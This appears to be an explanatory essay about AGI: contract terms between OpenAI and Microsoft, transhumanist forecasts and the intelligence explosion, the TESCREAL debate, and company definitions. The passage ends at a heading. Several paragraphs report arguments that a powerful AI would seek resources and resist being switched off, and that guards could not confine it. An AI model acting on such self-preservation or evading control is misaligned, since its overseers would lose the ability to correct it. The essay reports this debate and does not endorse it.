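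On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft ended OpenAI's sole authority to declare AGI. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or state the criteria they would apply. The companies also made a declaration less consequential by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. On 27 February 2026, they jointly stated that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (quoted by Willison). Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement.

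| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other firms' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
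| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes from this that the clause no longer applies. He is clearly right about the payments, but he is inferring the rest, since OpenAI did not announce that it had abolished the panel or changed the rule on research methods.

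Courts can interpret vague contract terms such as "reasonable" because they have a long line of earlier cases to guide them, but nobody had ever ruled on AGI. The two companies also had opposing interests. Under the 2025 terms, a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. Independent experts could have removed this conflict of interest, but the Charter's wording would still have been ambiguous. To apply it to GPT-5.5, they would have had to choose between tasks and jobs, and between a result like its 84.9% and one like its 6.3%.

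A contract can avoid this by naming a specific test, with a score and an examiner, but the test may then measure the wrong thing, as the profit threshold did. OpenAI and Microsoft chose dates and a cap on payments, which their accountants can check. The Charter's definition was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in the principles the company published that April. What OpenAI's leaders say about AGI, as its president, Greg Brockman, did in September 2026, no longer affects how long the company has to pay Microsoft.

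## The transhumanist argument that AGI will come

Transhumanists predicted AGI long before any large company made it a goal, and many saw it as a way to exceed human limits. They claim that computers will match the brain's processing power, that researchers will find a way to turn that power into intelligence, and that the resulting machines will build better ones. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. None of them implies that AGI would be good, and writers who agree on the forecast hold opposite views on whether it would be.

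### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement, which robot-vision programs also do, so one can ask how much computing the same job takes. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned in four steps:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.
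2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the brain should take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest, because size is only one way to compare the retina and the brain. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million), so scaling by neuron count would have given a hundredth of his answer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that he did scale by neuron count in earlier work, and got a tenth of his later figure.

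In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. The chess machine ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

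The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. The figures differ partly because Kurzweil counts everything the connections do, while Moravec estimates how much computation an efficient program would need to do the same job.

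Other experts' estimates differed by far more. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the machines of the day fell short by a factor of ten billion.

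Kurzweil replies that even large errors in the estimate move the date by relatively few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the date slips by ten years if the brain needs 1,000 times the estimated computing power, and by 33 years if it needs ten billion times as much. But this reply depends on the doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the delays become 20 and 66 years.

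### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He counts technology as such a process because engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

Kurzweil compared the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, beginning with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend was therefore much older than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

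He explains the trend with a simple model in which computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth.

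The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries instead get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power, then knowledge grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data:

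calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2025, the inner exponent is 1.25, and 3.4 to that power is about 4.62. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.7 as the power of 10, so $1,000 should have bought about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or two and a half times his estimate for a human brain. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023.

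Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. That is about $1,100 in 2001 prices, close enough for a comparison.

| | Calculations per second | Shortfall against the formula for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 5 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| The card, at its lowest precision and Nvidia's most favourable rating | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times |
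| The card, at ordinary 32-bit precision | 1 × 10¹⁴ | About 480 times |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because Kurzweil assumed that after 2000 computers would do simplified neural-network calculations, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. On that basis, the card has about a sixth of the power he ascribed to a brain. He also expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010, but the first to sustain 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on the standard benchmark was China's Tianhe-2, in 2013.

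Moravec's prediction was more accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and the card reaches his estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, even at ordinary precision. If his estimate is right, the hardware already exists, and if Kurzweil's is right, it is close.

The usual objection to such extrapolations is that exponential growth ends, as it did when rabbits introduced to Australia ran short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, which follows an S-shaped curve of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time, as relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps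 built from carbon nanotubes.

A few past successions don't guarantee another one on time, and the nanotube computers have not arrived. Much of the recent gain came from silicon chips that do many simple calculations at once, and from cutting the precision of each number from 32 bits to 4. Engineers can't cut precision much further, because a number needs at least one bit. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, adds that computers depend on increasingly scarce elements, and that the waste heat from ever-growing energy use would warm the planet. Kurzweil replies that the limits of matter and energy are more than a century away. In any case, AGI only requires growth to last until computers are powerful enough.

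### From computing power to a working mind

The transhumanists largely concede that a fast computer with no suitable program is no more intelligent than a slow one. Kurzweil calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The Singularity Institute, the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines might need to be much more powerful than a brain before they could think like one.

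Moravec gives hardware a larger role, holding that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he notes that robots began to succeed at tasks such as fast long-distance driving in the 1990s, when the speed of the computers available for robotics rose from 1 MIPS to as much as 100. This is evidence that weak computers had held researchers back, but it doesn't show that researchers will have a suitable method ready each time the hardware improves.

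Kurzweil proposes solving the software problem by copying the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every connection, and by 2030 he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan living brains from inside. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the underlying argument that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be a human-level AI. Whether the brain is a machine in the required sense is a dispute about physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical.

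Efforts to simulate the human brain have a poor record. As Pueyo recounts, the European Commission funded the €1 billion Human Brain Project to simulate a complete human brain as early as 2023. The project ended that year without doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, thought in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that designing superintelligence would be easier than reaching it by emulating brains.

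Another argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to find intelligence faster than a blind search did. Chalmers grants that a critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this objection in 2012. It has force because even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it did. Human evolution therefore shows that a search can find intelligence, but gives little idea of how long the search usually takes.

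Researchers might also build a machine that learns. The statistician Irving John Good assessed an early neural network for IBM in 1960 and came to think such networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine, according to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In 1998 Moravec described big computers "at the factory" that would learn from large sets of examples under human supervision. Manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies now develop and distribute language models in much the same way.

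Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, doubts that language models alone are enough for AGI. His own designs combine neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Vinge and Bostrom both treat the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. But the routes are not independent, since by Vinge's own account three of his four depend largely on better hardware: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", and close links between people and machines. The fourth is biological improvement of the human mind. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably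 easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. If he is right, minds greater than any today could arise without AGI, and that would not confirm the forecast about AGI.

### The intelligence explosion

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good asked what would happen after someone built a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", and he called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

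Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought people living before it could not foresee what would follow. He also distinguished the speed of thought from its quality, arguing that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would probably never produce a human insight. He called a machine that only thought faster than people "weakly" superhuman, and considered a different kind of mind the more important possibility.

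Speed alone can still give a dramatic result in theory. Suppose the designers of computers are themselves programs, and they take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years however many doublings follow. Chalmers, retelling this argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, points out that physical limits would stop the process well before speeds became infinite.

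Chalmers's main aim was to break Good's reasoning into premises that a critic could attack one at a time. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His AI is roughly AGI by the standard of an average person. The argument runs:

1. People will create AI before long.
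2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line of the argument holds only if there is no defeater. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead.

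The emulation and evolution arguments support the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that people will create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can refine the learning procedure or continue the training. Brain emulation is not, because a more accurate emulation of an average person would be no more intelligent than that person.

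This leaves a gap between the first two premises. Emulation gives the clearest reason to think that AI is possible, but it doesn't provide a way to get from AI to AI+. Machine learning does, but it needs separate evidence that it can reach human level. Chalmers answers that emulated researchers, running fast and in large numbers, would help to find an extendible method. That is reasonable, though it makes the step from AI to AI+ a research project of unknown length.

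The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The table compares two cases that start from a score of 100. In one, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and in the other, each gain is half the previous gain.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
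|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | More than 10,000 | 121.4 |

If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If each percentage gain is half the previous one, machines keep designing better machines forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Good's reasoning establishes only that each machine can improve on the last, which is true in both cases.

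Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects: Alan Turing helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

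The Turing example supports him less than he suggests. It shows that a gifted designer can achieve much more than an ordinary one on the same problem, whereas the proportionality thesis concerns a series of problems that may get harder as designers solve the easy ones. His point about speed is stronger because it doesn't depend on the thesis, but speed helps less where designers have to wait for a factory or an experiment.

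Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, complained on the website of the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but its definitions assume that all systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. For readers who reject that assumption, Chalmers offers a version of his argument that needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

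That link is doubtful for systems that are much better at some tasks than others. A program might keep getting better at writing programs without getting much better at making peace or judging people. Chalmers answers that it might then write another program that could do those things, but he leaves open how closely the abilities are connected.

### The record of the forecasts

All these arguments concern whether and how AGI would come. Putting a date on it has been harder.

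| Forecast | Date given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: a singularity | By 2021 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 2001: a brain's computing power for $1,000 | Around 2023 | Late |
| Kurzweil: AI able to do all that any human can | By 2029 | Open |
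| Kurzweil: the singularity | By 2045 | Open |

Yudkowsky later withdrew his estimate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's expectation that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have made. Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010. He said human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

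In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which he summarised as 86% accuracy. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2019, and they judged more than half false.

The two results cover different predictions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a forecaster who grades his own predictions decides what the vague ones meant, and it is easier to predict ten years ahead than twenty. Neither score is much evidence about 2029, because most of the predictions concerned particular devices, such as portable computers, and their uses, and skill at predicting those may not extend to predictions about minds.

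### Agreement on the forecast, disagreement on its value

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) separates three theses that people often treat as one: that an intelligence explosion will occur, that its products will be unfriendly to humans, and that it is inevitable. Writers who expect AGI disagree about the last two.

Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge into a civilisation that is still human, though most of its intelligence is not biological. He says the machines will seem "transcendent servants" to people who choose not to merge. Pueyo reports that Kurzweil also trusts free markets to keep AI in line with human interests. Pueyo disagrees, arguing that even machines that served the market perfectly could do great harm, because competition would favour the firms that grew fastest, whatever happened to workers or the environment.

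Vinge expected the singularity and feared it. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the worst. He didn't believe anyone could confine a mind that thought a million times faster than its guards, and he thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. Chalmers disagrees on this last point. He thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't occur, the most likely reason is that people or the machines decided not to proceed.

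Good changed his mind about whether such machines would help humanity survive. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he thought they might bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building one soon. In a 1998 note about his life, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

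Yudkowsky's group warned that an AI could harm people out of indifference rather than hatred, because it might have a use for the resources they need to live. Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence*, arguing that almost any goal gives a powerful machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the subject called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

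Goertzel rejects that conclusion. In 2010 he wrote a long criticism of what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI not proven friendly would almost certainly destroy humanity. He said nobody had given a rigorous argument for it. He has since campaigned for "beneficial AGI", which he wants many groups to develop in the open so that no single company or government has control.

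These disagreements do not affect the hardware estimates or the proportionality thesis, since Kurzweil and Yudkowsky could agree on every number and still disagree on whether to build AGI. But if enough people with the power to stop the work came to share Yudkowsky's view, the forecast could fail, because their opposition would be one of Chalmers's defeaters.

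## The influence of transhumanism on AI companies

Some of the transhumanists who predicted AGI knew or funded the founders of companies created to build it. These contacts and the funding are well documented. It is harder to establish what the founders believed, and harder still to say whether they would have pursued AGI without transhumanist influence.

### How DeepMind found its first investors

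In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes as the first organised transhumanist movement. Its members wanted intelligence and lifespan to expand without limit, and trusted free markets more than governments to bring this about. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to this circle, which debated its ideas on a mailing list. Yudkowsky later started his own list for discussing the singularity, called SL4 after "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about future technology is. The messages show who took part, but participants did not necessarily agree with what others wrote.

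Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, brought these ideas to wealthy people. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it more than $1.6 million. Its conference, the Singularity Summit, ran from 2006 to 2012.

Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a neuroscience unit of University College London. The third, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's brother. Legg had previously worked for Goertzel, and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to an article carried by SPE, an engineering society, he hesitated mid-sentence before telling the audience that his subject was how to build AGI. He later secured an investment from Thiel at Thiel's house in California. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were also early backers.

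This is the best-documented link between transhumanists and an AI company. The summit gave Hassabis listeners who took AGI seriously and access to a rich man who might pay for it. Anyone seeking money for such a project had good reason to go there, so his attendance is not evidence that he shared their beliefs.

Hassabis's later statements are better evidence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him as expecting that once AGI has helped to cure diseases and find new energy sources, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports his view that people will one day realise they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He clearly shares some of the transhumanists' hopes, but he could just as easily have got them from science fiction as from a summit.

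### Fear and rivalry at OpenAI

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged it $1 billion. According to Globaia, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had influenced both Musk and Thiel, and Musk called AGI the "biggest existential threat". Altman gave another reason in a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Transhumanist writers had done much to spread the fear of AGI, and that fear therefore helped produce another company pursuing it. Rivalry with Google also helped, and the email does not show which mattered more.

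Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, also funded AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda Research.

These sums are large, but the list of payments can be misleading. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation whose director advises xAI.

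### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why building AGI had become a goal. They argued that seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, drive the race to build it. They called the group TESCREAL, after the ideologies' initials.

| Ideology | Central idea | Associated people |
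|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed present human limits | Julian Huxley, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | More, Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will soon transform the world | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | Future minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | Yudkowsky |
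| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously to what people should do now | Bostrom, MacAskill |

According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that the seven ideologies have common origins and many of the same members (Globaia places Bostrom under four of them and Yudkowsky under three). They also found that the ideologies share discriminatory attitudes and an expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or doom, and that they have great influence among technology billionaires.

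In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes having been a longtermist "true believer" who came to think, by the end of 2019, that the philosophy could justify extreme acts. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each counts as much as a living person, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average. That is more than a hundred million times today's population, so almost any sacrifice now could seem worthwhile.

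Gebru and Torres's most serious charge is that transhumanism descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Seen & Unseen quotes his 1962 warning that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic". By the 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation, as a personal choice. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics and argue that it kept the old prejudices.

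Gebru and Torres cite as evidence messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a message he wrote in that period that contained a racial slur. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres objects that the apology left open whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Gebru and Torres also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

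Gebru and Torres also make a separate engineering argument that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead of general ones. Engineers test a product against a defined purpose, and they argue that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything. Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had obtained authoritative-sounding nonsense.

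### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who disagree with each other as if they shared one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym.

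James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), disputes the TESCREAL label from the left. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote a reply titled *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They discussed the acronym's flaws, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast. Left-wing futurists have little in common politically with the Extropians, who wanted markets to steer the future.

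Gebru and Torres accept that many AI researchers hold none of these views. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money, so the beliefs of ordinary staff do not refute it. Brennan also concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The TESCREAL argument is therefore right about shared assumptions, but people can share assumptions without belonging to one movement. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections.

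Brennan has a good answer to the arithmetic about future people. Philosophers mostly treat such results as paradoxes to solve rather than instructions to follow. People who reorganise their lives around the dangers of AI also usually expect AGI well before 2100 and think the danger is greater than one in a billion. Someone who thought AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive would have enough reason to worry without counting future people. Brennan concludes that the dispute over whether to put AI or climate change first is about facts, and seems right about that dispute.

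The appeal to eugenics is the weakest part of the argument. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, calls it a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view by its origins. Having a eugenicist ancestor, for example, does not make someone a eugenicist. Some defenders make the same mistake about the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' rhetoric to twentieth-century Christian theology, but that origin has no bearing on whether the critics are right.

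The movement's ancestry would matter if the old attitudes persisted in it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". The messages and the scoring system show that some prominent people held such attitudes or ranked others by IQ. Showing that the attitudes are widespread would require surveying a representative sample of AI developers and comparing them with people in other professions.

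Interviews are scarce. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life for his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that the promises made by Moravec and Kurzweil closely resemble Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, which supports Gebru and Torres's point about paradise and doom. But the book came out the year DeepMind was founded, so it cannot show what people at today's companies believe.

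The engineering argument is partly right, and its strength does not depend on any link to Huxley. Nobody can list everything the public will ask of a general system, but a buyer can test it for one use, as an insurer does when it tries a language model on old letters. The argument therefore supports limiting general systems to tested uses. It supports a ban on building them only if developers cannot enforce those limits.

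Gebru and Torres also point to harm that has already happened. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Investors walked away from Lesan, a company that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models perform poorly in those languages. These cases are good reasons to criticise how companies build and advertise large models, whatever the companies' founders believe.

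### Promises, money and definitions

Belsunces Gonçalves puts more weight on investors. The paper describes "deep hype", in which the promise is so large, vague and distant that almost nobody can check it, and investors keep funding it. Hype about an ordinary product, by contrast, fades when the product disappoints. The paper draws on statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI, and sorts the vagueness into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

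Forecasts of when AGI will arrive illustrate the pattern. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and four months later he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Such dates are near enough to create urgency, but they are imprecise and can be revised. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in what was then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up.

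Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the same promises shape policy by letting companies present themselves as both the source of a great danger and the best able to manage it. Altman warned the US Senate about AI in May 2023. He also has a stake in Worldcoin, a venture marketed as an identity and finance system for the age of AI, so he stands to profit from both the problem and a remedy.

The paper shows that vague promises are useful to people raising money, but not that the promises brought the money in. It includes no interviews with investors, who may have invested for a share of ChatGPT's revenue. It also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony when it came out in March, before the testimony. The theory is hard to test because hope, fear, calls for regulation and opposition to regulation all count as signs of deep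 hype. Some of the promises also have dates, so they are not all vague. By 2029, people will know whether AGI arrived by Legg's date, provided they can agree on what counts as AGI.

Definitions also contain political choices. The definition in OpenAI's Charter, for example, leaves out unpaid care. A definition based on school mathematics and general knowledge favours what schools teach over qualities such as patience with someone who is ill and frightened. Such choices are unavoidable, but when a company makes its own definition a goal for the whole world, the people whose work would change have had no say in what counts as success.

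### Why people want AGI and whether they can build it

None of these explanations settles whether AGI is possible, but motives do affect how far one should trust a forecast. People who are raising money, or who hope to live forever, may mistake weak evidence for strong evidence, so it is sensible to check their claims against results from other people. Motives also affect what people try. If AGI needs enormous amounts of computing, only people who already believe in it are likely to pay for the attempt.

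Whether a method works does not depend on what its inventor hoped to achieve with it. In *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement partly to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. One Cosmist, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, wanted humanity to live in space, and in 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. Engineers who do not share that goal still use the equation, for example to launch weather satellites.

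## What AI companies say they are trying to build

Since the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have each changed the name of their goal, the criterion for reaching it or when they expect to reach it. Their leaders explained some of these changes, and readers can compare those explanations with what the companies stood to gain.

### OpenAI's five levels and its limits on superintelligence

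OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but inside the company its leaders have also used a scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had shown staff five levels:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which act for a user over several days.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
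5. Organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and close to level 2. Only level 2 includes a human standard and a rule about tools. The numbering also implies that abilities arrive in this order, but a model might produce new mathematics (level 4) before it can complete a three-day task (level 3).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less attached to the term AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him in 2024 as saying he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", because people would not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", since everyone defines it differently.

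In late November 2026 OpenAI published a statement about superintelligence that does not mention AGI. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* attributes the statement to Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the aims its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

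The Charter describes a level of ability that OpenAI wants to reach, while the new statement describes a limit that nobody should exceed too soon. Such a limit needs a measurement that rival companies will accept. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests.

### How perplexity works

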